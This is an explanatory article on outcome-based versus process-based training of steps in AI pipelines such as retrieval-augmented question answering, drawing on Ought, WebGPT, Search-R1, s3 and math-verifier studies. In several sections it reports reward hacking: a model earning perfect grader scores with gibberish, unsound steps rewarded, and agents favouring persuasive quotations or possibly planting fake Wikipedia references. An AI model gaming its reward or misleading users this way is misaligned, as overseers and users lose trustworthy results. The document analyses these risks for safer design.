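# Where to let end-to-end optimization into an otherwise human-designed pipeline

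## What does it mean to optimize one step of a designed pipeline for the final result?

Many AI systems are pipelines, in which a designer gives each step a role and each step passes its output to the next. For example, a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, which answers questions from documents, may turn a question into search queries, fetch pages, pick out the useful ones and write an answer from them. Language models now fill many of these roles, and developers can train them in two ways. They can teach a step to do what a competent person, or a model they trust, would do at that point. Or they can adjust the step according to how well the pipeline's final result scores, and accept whatever behaviour raises the score.

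The second way is end-to-end optimization, which a developer can apply to only part of the chain. For example, they can tune the search queries for the final score and leave every other step as people specified it. Where to allow such tuning is a design decision that matters for safety, because a step tuned for the final score may stop doing the job its designer had in mind.

### A pipeline in six steps

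Take a pipeline that answers research questions, and ask it whether iron supplements help people who are tired but not anaemic.

| Step | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clarify the question | The user's wording | A precise version: which people, what dose, what counts as help |
| 2. Write queries | The clarified question | A few search queries |
| 3. Select documents | The clarified question and the search results | The numbers of the documents to keep |
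| 4. Extract passages | The clarified question and the kept documents | Quoted passages |
| 5. Write the answer | The clarified question and the passages | A draft answer |
| 6. Check it | The draft and the passages | The answer, corrected if need be, or a refusal |

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, sketches a similar literature review, also about iron supplements. Their research organisation, Ought, was then building an AI research assistant called Elicit. The right-hand column of the table describes the interfaces, meaning what one step may pass to the next. Some are narrow (step 3 passes a list of numbers) and some are wide (step 2 passes free text).

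A little notation helps. Call the user's question $m_0$ and the message that step $k$ passes on $m_k$. Each step is a rule for producing a message from its input, and since language models involve chance, the rule gives probabilities:

$$m_k \sim \pi_k(\cdot \mid h_k)$$

Here $h_k$ is whatever the interfaces let step $k$ receive: the question, some earlier messages, the search results. The final reward is a number $R(m_0, m_6)$. In question-answering experiments it usually compares the answer with a reference answer, using exact match (1 or 0) or an F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. The messages $m_1$ to $m_5$ affect the reward only through their effect on later steps. Poor queries therefore receive full reward if the final answer happens to be right, while even excellent queries earn nothing if step 5 garbles the evidence.

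A process reward $r_k(h_k, m_k)$, by contrast, scores one step's message on its own merits. For step 2, it might be the share of known relevant studies that the queries find. For step 4, it might be whether the passages are quoted accurately and are relevant to the question. A step is frozen if its rule $\pi_k$ does not change during training. Its messages can still change because its inputs do. For example, a frozen answer writer produces different answers once a newly trained query writer feeds it different documents.

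In many current systems, steps 2 to 4 repeat. A search agent, for example, is a language model that decides what to look up and reads the results, and it may do this several times before it answers. Each repetition adds messages to the chain, but the final reward still scores only the last message.

### Copying people and repeating what scored well

To train step 2 by imitation, a developer asks, say, medical librarians to write queries for a few thousand clarified questions. Training then raises $\log \pi_2(m_2^* \mid h_2)$, the log-probability that the model writes the librarian's query $m_2^*$. The target exists before the model produces anything, and training doesn't require knowing how the final answer turned out. The drawback is cost. *SAGE* (2026), which concerns making training data for search agents, says recent work has turned to the final reward because demonstrations of whole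 searches are expensive to collect, whereas the final reward requires only pairs of questions and correct answers.

Reinforcement learning (RL) has no demonstration to copy. The pipeline runs several times on the same question, the runs differ by chance, and each gets a score. Training then makes the messages in high-scoring runs more probable and those in low-scoring runs less so. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* gives this reading of the basic policy-gradient rule, which for step $k$ of a pipeline, with adjustable parameters $\theta_k$, looks like this:

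$$\nabla_{\theta_k} J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - b)\,\nabla_{\theta_k} \log \pi_k(m_k \mid h_k)\big]$$

$J$ is the average final reward, and $b$ is a baseline, commonly the average score on that question. Imitation raises the log-probability of the librarian's message, while this method uses the log-probability of the model's own attempt, weighted by how far the run's score exceeded the baseline.

Some arithmetic shows how blunt this is. Suppose the iron pipeline runs eight times and three runs end in the right answer. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used version of RL, subtracts the group's mean score, 0.375, and divides by its standard deviation, about 0.48. Every message in a successful run gets a weight of about +1.29, and every message in a failed run about −0.77. A successful run in which step 3 picked an irrelevant study, which step 4 then ignored, still gives step 3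 its +1.29. (Had all eight runs failed, or all succeeded, the weights would be zero and the question would teach nothing.)

*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement, with eight runs per problem and the same outcome reward for every role. It found that wrong and unfinished outputs were rewarded when they were part of successful runs, and labelled them "rewarded but wrong". The underlying problem is working out which step earned the score, which is called credit assignment. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that RL amounts to "sucking supervision through a straw" because it raises the probability of every word in a successful attempt, including the wrong turns.

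Why does it work at all, then? Over thousands of questions good queries precede right answers more often than bad ones do, and the accidents tend to cancel. But averaging removes only what has no connection with success. A habit that regularly accompanies high scores will grow even if it contributes nothing to them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a formula for this, borrowed from evolutionary biology. For any trait that one can read off a model's output, the change in its average level over one update is

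$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where $s$ is the amount of the trait in an output and $\omega$ is the factor by which the update multiplied that output's probability. The formula is bookkeeping, and does not forecast where training will go. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, the reward depended only on an action's hidden quality, and the trait merely correlated with quality. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative.

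Soubki and colleagues also trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a hint in each prompt, and rewarded it only for correct answers. When at least half of the training hints were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. This is a less pure case of hitchhiking than the simulation, because a hint that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, so following it helped a weak model earn reward. Still, the model learned to defer to hints, which the designer had not asked for. A query writer could similarly learn to add the name of some popular health site to every query.

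But a step trained by imitation only learns to do what its demonstrators do, while RL, as Karpathy also said, can find solutions that a person might never have come up with.

A developer can use RL with a process reward $r_k$ instead of the final reward $R$. For example, *s3* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system, DeepRetrieval, that trained a query writer by RL on standard measures of search quality, without regard to the answer. But it is hard to find a process reward that can be computed automatically and trusted. Half-finished work is harder to grade than a final answer, which can be checked against a reference, so developers often use another language model as the grader. Karpathy recalled a run in which a model's scores on mathematics problems suddenly became perfect. Its solutions began sensibly and then trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", a string to which the grading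 model gave full marks. This is called gaming, or reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. The model exploited a flaw in the grader, and a grader of intermediate steps can be exploited in the same way.

### Ought's spectrum

Stuhlmüller and Byun placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. Their outcome-based example is MuZero, DeepMind's program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data. One of its three networks, the "dynamics" network, looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But training tuned all three networks together for reward, so the dynamics network need not represent the game in a way a person could read. Their process-based example is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not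 because they had seen a series of such telescopes succeed. In a process-based AI system, people break the task into parts they understand and supervise each part directly.

No neural network is at the pure process end of the spectrum. As Ought concedes, every layer inside a network takes whatever form makes the whole network work well. A query writer trained by imitation is still a black box internally, and people specified only the job it does. So a system's position on the spectrum depends on how large the parts are that people judge by a separate standard.

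Most of the interest lies in the middle, for which the post offers three designs.

In the *search engine*, the designer breaks the question of whether a result is good into smaller questions, such as whether its author is an expert in the field, and trains a network to answer each one. The designer uses user ratings only at the end, to fit a tiny network that combines those answers into a ranking. The ratings therefore determine how much expertise counts in the ranking, but not who is judged to be an expert.

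The *question answerer* has separate models for turning questions into search queries, turning retrieved pages into extracts, and turning long answers into summaries. In the process-based version, each model learns from human demonstrations or feedback. The intermediate version changes only the first model, which learns whatever query strategy leads to highly rated final answers instead of copying human queries. In the iron pipeline, this corresponds to optimizing step 2 for the outcome and holding the extracting and writing steps to human standards. Ought names WebGPT, OpenAI's web-browsing question answerer, as a system of this sort.

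In the *business adviser*, the step that proposes actions imitates actions that people chose in foresight, and outcomes do not tune it. A separate black-box predictor of long-term results then picks among proposals that look about equally good beforehand. Outcomes govern that choice and presumably the fitting of the predictor, since it has to learn about long-term results somehow.

Ought puts all three under one heading, but outcome-based tuning can change much more in some than in others. In the mixing network, it can adjust only a handful of numbers. If people's foresight is sound, the worst the adviser's predictor can do is pick the least wise item on a list that they would have accepted anyway. The query writer composes free text, and the design doesn't limit what it writes. "In between" is therefore imprecise, and it helps to ask exactly what a developer has done.

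### Which steps, what signal, whose weights

Phrases like "trained end to end" run together three matters that vary independently.

One difference between these systems is which steps they train. *s3* trains only the search model, which writes queries, selects documents and decides when to stop. A frozen language model then writes the answer. The reward is the accuracy of that answer minus the accuracy the same frozen model reaches from a plain search on the original question. Jiang and colleagues kept only training questions on which the plain search fails, so the subtracted term is always zero and the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. *Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2023) had already used RL to tune a query rewriter on the score of another model's answer. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement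 Learning* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained a query rewriter, a document selector and an answer writer together, but kept the search engine fixed. *Agentic-R* (2026) freezes the document retriever only while the search agent trains, then uses the agent's searches to train the retriever.

A trained step may receive more than one training signal. In the system of Chen and colleagues, all three trained steps first imitate prepared examples. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes starting this way as typical. The steps then share one final reward, the F1 score of the answer, but each also has its own process penalty: the rewriter loses 0.5 for producing more than four sub-questions, the selector loses 1 for repeated or malformed document numbers, and the writer loses 0.5 for running too long.

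Changing only the training signal changes what a step learns. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) rewarded the same search step in one run for the correctness of the final answer, and in another for finding sufficient evidence, which they checked roughly by looking for the reference answer in the retrieved text. Search improved faster with the evidence reward than with the final-answer reward, but the answer writer's ability to use what the search found barely changed. They prefer a third reward, which the search step earns when the evidence is sufficient and the answer writer does not decline to answer, so it depends on what happens downstream but not on whether the final answer is correct.

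The steps can also share weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, or have separate ones. Chen and colleagues used one language model for all three trained steps, with a different prompt for each role, to save computation. Zeng and colleagues compared one set of trainable weights for all roles with a separate set for each type of role, under the same outcome reward. Separate weights learned faster and usually reached a higher peak. With shared weights, the roles that set the final answer, whose outputs were much shorter, accounted for more than an equal share of each update, and the roles that did the solving learned slowly.

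Sharing weights also limits what a developer can freeze. If the query writer and the checker in the iron pipeline are the same model with different prompts, training it to write better queries also changes the checker, even if no reward depends on the checks. To keep the checker fixed, a developer has to give it its own weights.

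## Why not optimize every step, or none?

The simplest rules for a pipeline are to tune every step for the final reward or to tune none. In 2022, Ought argued for staying close to the second rule. Most of the reasons for tuning only some steps come from objections to that argument and from two experiments on mathematics problems.

### What goes wrong when outcomes train everything

Many of the questions people most want help with have no outcome to train on. Ought's example is a forecast of a vaccine's long-term consequences, which nobody can score for decades. Outcomes arrive quickly for other tasks, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in a short conversation. Training only on outcomes may therefore produce AI that is good at persuasion long before it produces AI that is good at policy. Ought proposes breaking a long task into short ones that people can demonstrate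 or judge now. In the iron pipeline, for instance, people can check whether step 4 quoted a study accurately without following patients for ten years.

Where an outcome measure does exist, it is usually a proxy that measures whether things seem good, rather than whether they are. Ought argues that, as systems become more capable, optimization will favor whatever makes high scores easiest to get. If corrupting a sensor or an institution is easier than doing the work, training will eventually lead the system to do that instead.

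Joint tuning also makes the parts lose their separate meaning, as with MuZero's "dynamics" network. Ought concedes that end-to-end training could almost always improve a system on any one metric, but people can then no longer interpret the components in isolation. In the iron pipeline, the "clarified question" from step 1 could become a set of hints that happen to help step 5, which would mislead a person reading it to check that the system had understood the user. It would take experiments to find out how far this goes in practice.

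These complaints don't apply equally to every pipeline. A system that answers factual questions with known answers has plenty of outcomes, so the complaint about missing outcomes doesn't apply to it, but the other two still do.

### What goes missing when outcomes train nothing

The history of machine learning counts against having people specify every part of a system. Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems, and end-to-end ones replaced them. Ought admits that the structured systems were much worse on standard benchmarks and that nobody knew how to make them competitive. It partly blames the large laboratories, which had better infrastructure for RL on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process, and preferred RL on outcomes even where it worked worse. That may explain some individual choices, but it is a weak explanation for why both fields moved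 to end-to-end systems.

Imitation also limits how well each step can perform, because a step learns only what its demonstrators do. The whole pipeline can still do things no librarian can, since a chain of imitated steps could read four hundred studies in an afternoon.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised this point against a version of process-based training that uses an approval reward, in which an overseer judges how useful a step will be without seeing what follows. Suppose an AI system is designing an aeroplane and proposes to email the bolt supplier to ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be exactly the right question, but training will favour it only if the overseer can pick it out from a thousand similar but useless proposals, and an overseer who hasn't followed the project closely can't do that. Byrnes saw a similar difficulty with steps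 meant to resolve the system's uncertainty. The overseer can't see what the system doesn't know, and so rewards questions that look informative. Some good moves also have reasons that no person can follow in advance, such as the famous 37th move by DeepMind's AlphaGo in one of its Go matches.

If the system never learns from results, its capability has to come from the overseer's foresight or from whatever the model learned before. Byrnes suspected that very advanced AI would lose so much capability this way that it might achieve nothing of significance. He allowed that the AI of the time might lose no capability, or even gain some, and his argument assumed that future systems would learn mainly by planning and trial and error, not from human text. A milder form of the argument applies to ordinary pipelines. A librarian can tell a sensible query from a silly one, but will struggle to rank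 fifty sensible queries by how well they suit a particular search engine, whereas running the queries would show which work best in seconds.

### Would a modular system stay modular?

Ought recognised that if a developer built a pipeline whose steps were all judged by human standards, there would be strong pressure to tune its components for the overall metric. But it thought an advanced process-based system might resist that pressure. For example, one component might propose changing some weights because the change improves results, even though it blurs the division of labour. The component would have to explain its reasoning, and another would weigh the benefits and drawbacks, then reject the change because it breaks the rule that each component has a role that makes sense apart from the global objective.

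Ivan Vendrov, replying to the post, accepted that such an evaluator would work but asked why anyone would install one. The people who maintain a deployed system face strong pressure to tune it end to end for the outcome metric, and the rule would keep them from doing so. This objection seems right, because the self-regulating system stays modular only if its owners already want modularity more than the extra performance, and the mechanism gives them no reason to. Ought itself thought its account held only for individual systems, and only given a fairly sharp distinction between components with a clear role and those without one.

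Vendrov had a different reason to expect modular systems to survive: they can be cheaper. To control a robotic arm, a company could train one network that turns camera images directly into motor commands. Or it could connect a generic vision network to a generic action network through a shared representation of objects. Developers can spread the cost of training generic networks over many applications, so the second design is likely to be much cheaper, at least while training costs more than running the models. Language models already worked this way when Vendrov wrote, since hardly anyone outside the largest companies trained one from scratch.

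The economic argument explains why current search systems such as *s3* freeze a large general-purpose model and train a smaller one around it. But the argument applies only to the expensive shared parts. Tuning a small query writer for the final score takes little compute, so the argument gives no reason to avoid it. A shared part is also not necessarily held to human standards. Vendrov himself was unsure whether a fine-tuned language model has the safety profile of a process-based system or an outcome-based one.

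### Two experiments in mathematics

Much of this was argued without data. The first thorough comparison on a language task came later in 2022, when Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on 7,118 grade-school word problems (*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*). The steps in this study were lines of one model's reasoning rather than separate components, but the choice of training signal was the same.

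In the process-based version, the model imitated solutions that people had written. In the outcome-based version, the researchers gave the model five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They kept the solutions that ended in the right number, trained the model on those, and repeated the cycle. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions, and the researchers selected either the most common answer or one chosen using the scores of a verifier, a model that scores solutions. Researchers in both this experiment and the later one call the verifier a reward model, although it learns from labels of correctness and not from people's preferences. An outcome-trained verifier learns from whether a solution reached the right answer, while a process-trained one learns from people's judgements of each step.

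The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong. For each model, they also had people read 200 solutions that reached the right answer and look for faulty steps.

| How the model learned | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Commonest answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for the final answer | Commonest answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
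| Imitating human solutions | Process-trained verifier | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome-trained verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reward for the final answer | Outcome-trained verifier | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reward from an outcome-trained verifier | Outcome-trained verifier | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Imitation and final-answer reward got nearly the same share of final answers right, although imitation needed a full written solution for each problem and final-answer reward needed only a number. The methods differed in how sound their reasoning was. One model correctly worked out that a man uses 12 face masks every two days, but one of its steps stated that there are two days in a day. The reasoning figures are noisy because raters often disagreed. Counting only the errors that both raters saw lowers the 19.8% figure to 7.9%, and counting any error that either saw raises it to 31.7%. But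 the gap in reasoning between the two methods appeared both with and without a verifier.

The last row of the table shows that, surprisingly, rewarding the model with an outcome-trained verifier's score instead of the final answer more than halved the faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues found that this verifier agreed with people's labels of individual steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that a model finds it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer internally. They also warn against relying on this elsewhere. In arithmetic, a wrong step usually spoils the answer, so rewarding right answers mostly rewards right steps. In other work, bad conduct can increase the reward, as when an assistant raises users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them. Mathematics therefore suits outcome rewards, but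 even there they left more faulty reasoning.

The next year, OpenAI ran a much larger study, *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder set. They tested each verifier by best-of-n, drawing n attempts at a problem and keeping the one the verifier ranked highest. The process-trained verifier picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, and its lead over the outcome-trained verifier widened as n grew. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts each, the process-trained verifier scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the outcome-trained verifier and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. On three of the four groups of exams, the outcome-trained verifier did worse than taking the most common answer.

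The two large verifiers had learned from different solutions, so this was not a clean comparison. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained small verifiers on identical solutions, using the large process-trained verifier in place of human labellers. Each small verifier learned from one of three kinds of label: the large verifier's label for every step up to the first mistake, its single label for the whole solution, or a check of the final answer. Step labels did best at every quantity of data, and whole-solution labels beat the final-answer check. Part of the benefit seems to come from not rewarding correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, and part from knowing where a solution went wrong.

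Lightman and colleagues attribute the small difference DeepMind found in final answers to how little process supervision it used. DeepMind had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, and in the small-scale tests a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision.

Researchers call the performance lost by using a safer method an alignment tax, and Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision had a negative one, since it was both safer and better. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), limited that finding to mathematics. It also described a model trained by rewarding each correct step, but the experiment did not train the solution-writing model on the verifier's scores. The verifier only chose among finished solutions, which is much less likely to exploit its flaws than thousands of rounds of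 RL. Uesato and colleagues had run RL against both kinds of verifier, starting from the imitation-trained model, and the error rates were about equal, at 12.9% with the process-trained verifier and 12.7% with the outcome-trained one.

Human step labels are expensive, so later researchers looked for substitutes. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. It also describes an earlier method, Math-Shepherd, that judges a step by sampling continuations from it and checking whether they reach the right answer. As *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out, it is seldom clear whether a single action by an agent was correct, so developers often have to estimate its quality from eventual outcomes. But a process reward estimated from outcomes is no longer an independent standard for the step.

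### What a theorem settles, and what it leaves open

One argument for process rewards is that credit assignment is hard when only outcomes are rewarded. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) showed that this disadvantage can be much smaller than it looks.

They consider a learner with a fixed set of recorded runs, each $H$ steps long. The learner sees every state and action but only the total reward of each run. It looks for step rewards $\hat r$ whose sums best fit those totals, and uses them to predict how well some new policy $\pi$ would do. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error obeys

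$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathsf{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{|\mathcal D|}}$$

$J(\pi)$ is the policy's true average reward, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is its predicted average reward. $|\mathcal D|$ is the number of recorded runs, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration, and $\lesssim$ omits a constant. The important term is $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$, which measures coverage. To compute it, divide how often the new policy takes each action in each state by how often $\pi_{\text{off}}$, the policy that produced the data, does so, and take the largest ratio.

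Coverage of single steps is enough for learning from run totals, though researchers had feared that coverage of whole runs would be needed. Suppose the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make a certain choice at each of twenty steps, and the choices are independent. The factor is then 2 for each step but $2^{20}$, more than a million, for the whole run. The fear was reasonable, because an estimate fitted to totals could overrate the queries and underrate the extracted passages by the same amount. But if many runs pass through the same state and then continue differently, such errors have to cancel in every continuation, so they can do little damage.

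The result depends on three conditions: the data cover what the new policy will do, the true reward function is among those under consideration, and different runs pass through the same states. In a language model that produces one token at a time, the state is the entire text so far, so different histories never reach the same state. Jia and colleagues note that the step-level factor then becomes essentially as large as the one for whole runs. That may be part of why step labels helped so much in OpenAI's experiment. The result could apply better to a pipeline with narrow interfaces, because many different searches can end in the same list of documents.

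A follow-up, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), found a stricter limit when the learner has to gather its own data, as in most RL. The paper gives an efficient algorithm for a broad class of problems, but it also constructs a two-step task where the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes alone grows exponentially with $d$, the number of features that determine the reward. With a reward for each step, the number grows roughly with $d^2$.

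This argument does not address gaming, because the theorem defines the final reward as the sum of the true step rewards, so anything that raises it is good. If a grader instead added 0.2 to any answer citing a well-known health site, the fitted step rewards would be higher for queries that name the site, and more data would only make the estimate of that extra reward more precise.

In a second theorem, Jia and colleagues prove that a system trained to maximize advantages has the same best policy as one trained directly on the final reward. A step's advantage is how much it raises the expected final reward above the policy's average from the same state. Developers can therefore use advantages as inexpensive step labels, but these labels carry over every flaw in the final reward. Only an independent standard, such as a person's judgement of whether a passage is relevant, can conflict with that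 reward.

### Choosing for each step

Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise. They cite chip layout, where engineers can measure power consumption and area, while a process-based approach would need detailed expert knowledge of how to design a layout. They were choosing a method for a whole task, but one pipeline can contain steps of both sorts. In the iron pipeline, people can only roughly predict which queries will work, and the results are very informative. A person can check directly whether step 4 quoted a study fairly, and the final reward is a poor guide to this because a distorted quotation can still lead to the expected answer.

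Even Ought accepted some outcome-based optimization. It thought the world would probably be in good shape if, by the time AI transforms society, most systems were largely process-based, with "small amounts of outcome-based optimization". How much counts as small depends on the step. A few thousand training runs on the query writer may do little harm, but the same training on the checker in step 6 could teach it to approve whatever the grader rewards.

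## What is gained by training the search step, the answer step or both?

Question answering with a search engine is a good place to measure how much outcome tuning helps at each step, because researchers have trained the search step alone, the answer step alone and both together, often on the same questions. However, most benchmarks give a single score, which can rise because the system finds better evidence, reasons better from that evidence, or phrases its answers in a form the grader accepts.

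### WebGPT began by copying people

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each turn, the model received the question, part of a web page and a list of its past actions, then issued one command, such as running a Bing search, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. After browsing, it used the question and the quoted passages to write an answer. In the iron pipeline, browsing would cover steps 2 to 4, and answering would be step 5.

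The researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser, and about 21,500 comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers. Nearly all the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers trained one model to imitate the demonstrators' commands and a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then trained the imitating model further with RL, using the reward model's score as the final reward. As an alternative to RL, they tried best-of-n, in which the imitating model made 4, 16 or 64 attempts at a question and the reward model picked one.

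Picking the best of 64 answers worked better than RL. Compared with the imitating model's ordinary answers, people preferred the best-of-64 answers 68% of the time and the RL model's answers 58% of the time. Combining RL with best-of-n added little, so the final systems used only imitation and best-of-n. People preferred the strongest system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

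Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. Sixty-four attempts use more computation and reach more websites, and the reward model can then evaluate what they found. The reward model was also trained mainly on answers from models trained by imitation, with and without selection, so RL may have exploited its mistakes more easily. They add that careful tuning of the imitation-trained model had already closed much of the gap they first saw between that model and RL. When a step trained by imitation is poorly tuned, outcome optimization looks better than it is, and this problem comes up again in later work.

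Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives WebGPT as its example of a pipeline in which only the query writer learns from outcomes rather than by copying people. This description is wrong in two ways. The model first learned to browse by copying people's commands, including their queries. When the researchers used RL, they tuned browsing and answering together, so the answer step was not held to a separate human standard. The strongest system used no RL, and it used outcomes only to choose which of 64 finished attempts to keep.

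During RL training, the researchers had the model write 15 more answers from the same quoted passages after every complete run. They did this because differences in answering explained slightly more of the variation in the reward model's score than differences in browsing did, even though answering took far fewer steps. The extra answers roughly halved the number of complete runs that training needed. They also help with credit assignment, because any difference in score among sixteen answers written from the same passages must come from the answering.

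Nakano and colleagues also saw how a reward on the final answer could distort the browsing. The people comparing answers judged factual claims by the passages the model had quoted, so training favoured passages they would find convincing, whether or not these fairly represented the evidence. The researchers saw early signs of this in WebGPT's habit of accepting whatever a question assumed. They also noted that if the browser could fill in forms, the model could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. No human demonstrator would have done this, but RL would probably reinforce it if the model ever happened to try it. WebGPT could not, because it could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links. Some later search agents did game their rewards.

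### One model for everything, or only a searcher

Four years later, *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a single language model to search and answer without demonstrations. The model writes out its reasoning, and whenever it writes a search query, the system pauses it, fetches three passages from Wikipedia and adds them to the text. The model then continues and can search again before it answers. The only reward is for a final answer that exactly matches the reference answer.

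The text of a run contains both words the model wrote and passages the search engine returned. Jin and colleagues excluded the retrieved passages from the training update, which would otherwise have made the model more likely to generate them too. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average exact match over seven sets of questions was 43.1% with this exclusion and 34.3% without it. An untrained model given the results of one plain search scored 30.4%. The model also learned to search more often as training went on.

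The smaller 3-billion-parameter model gained less, reaching 33.6% at best against 27.0% for plain search. Results also depended on the RL algorithm. Starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model, PPO (proximal policy optimization, an older method that trains a second network to estimate expected reward) reached 43.1%, while GRPO reached 35.0%. GRPO did slightly better when training started from a version of the model already trained to follow instructions. Differences of a few points between search systems may therefore have little to do with which steps their developers trained.

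*s3* took the opposite approach to Search-R1 and trained only the searcher. Jiang and colleagues call its reward Gain Beyond RAG:

$$\mathrm{GBR}(Q) = \mathrm{Acc}\big(G(Q, D_{\text{s3}}), A\big) - \mathrm{Acc}\big(G(Q, D_{\text{RAG}}), A\big)$$

$Q$ is the question, $A$ is the reference answer and $G$ is the frozen answering model. $D_{\text{s3}}$ is the set of documents the searcher chose, and $D_{\text{RAG}}$ is the top three results for the original question. $\mathrm{Acc}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is therefore 1 when only the searcher's documents lead to a correct answer, −1 when only the plain search results do, and 0 otherwise.

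In practice the −1 never occurs, because the training set includes only questions on which plain search fails. This filtering saves computation, but it also means the searcher is never penalized for causing a wrong answer where plain search would have led to a right one. s3 reduces this risk by starting each search from the same results as plain search, but the searcher can still discard a document that the answering model needed.

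The filtering also qualifies the paper's best-known claim, that s3 needs only about 2,400 training examples against Search-R1's 170,000. Those 2,400 examples, used in 20 training steps of 120 questions each, came from a pool of 70,286. To create that pool, the researchers ran a 14-billion-parameter model with plain search on 169,615 questions and removed those it answered correctly. Selecting the few training questions therefore required running a large model on the whole collection. Search-R1 had no such filter and might also have learned faster with one. Still, s3 trained much faster, taking 114 minutes against 3,780 for Search-R1 on the same hardware.

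### How much of the gain was answer format?

Exact match is so strict that if the reference is "Barack Obama", a full sentence naming him scores 0. Jiang and colleagues therefore also used a more lenient measure, which accepts a response if the reference appears anywhere in it or if a language model judges that it does. They also gave the documents that Search-R1 had retrieved to a frozen answering model, so the two searchers can be compared without Search-R1's trained answering. The scores below are averages over six sets of questions, all with 7-billion-parameter answering models.

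| Search | Answering model | Lenient accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Frozen | 31.3% | 10.6% |
| None | Trained by RL | 31.4% | 27.3% |
| Plain search | Frozen | 48.5% | 13.9% |
| Several searches, by prompting only | Frozen | 51.6% | 14.5% |
| Search-R1's searcher | Frozen | 54.0% | 17.3% |
| s3's searcher | Frozen | 56.1% | 17.7% |
| Search-R1, trained whole | Trained with the searcher | 52.7% | 43.6% |

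The first two rows show the effect of answer format most clearly. RL without any search more than doubled exact match but left lenient accuracy unchanged. The model had learned to give a bare name or date instead of a sentence.

The same thing seems to account for most of Search-R1's gain. Replacing plain search with Search-R1's searcher, while keeping the answering model frozen, adds 3.4 points of exact match and 5.5 points of lenient accuracy. Using the trained answer step as well adds another 26.3 points of exact match but lowers lenient accuracy by 1.3 points. That step therefore accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the total rise in exact match, from 13.9% to 43.6%.

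Training the answer step may still have been useful. The lenient measure favours long responses, because a model that mentions two or three candidates has more chances of including the right one. The trained model gives short answers, so its 1.3-point deficit may not reflect worse answering. The two systems also worked from different material, since Search-R1 answers at the end of its own reasoning while the frozen model receives only the documents. On two of the three sets of questions that require combining several facts, the fully trained system was ahead by almost a point even on the lenient measure. Format can also matter, for instance when another program has to read the answer. But a developer can usually get a short answer by asking for one, which carries much less risk than tuning the answer step for the final score.

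Jiang and colleagues conclude that training only the searcher is better than training end to end. With the same frozen answering model, s3's searcher beats Search-R1's by 2.1 points, but the lead shrinks to about one point when the frozen model is larger or is Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. On MuSiQue, the set with the longest chains of facts, Search-R1's searcher is ahead with all three answering models. s3 gains 4.5 points over several untrained, prompted searches. This is perhaps the fairest estimate of what its RL adds to the search step. The gain is useful but much smaller than the headline improvements in exact match.

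s3 also differs from Search-R1 in ways other than which steps were trained. It had filtered questions, a separate step for selecting documents and a more lenient reward. The reward seems to matter most. When Jiang and colleagues trained s3 with exact match as its reward, lenient accuracy with Claude 3 Haiku fell from 58.9% to 50.5%, slightly below plain search at 51.1%. A frozen model that usually answers in sentences rarely earns an exact match, however good its documents are, so exact match is a poor measure of the search. It works for Search-R1 because the answer step can learn the required format.

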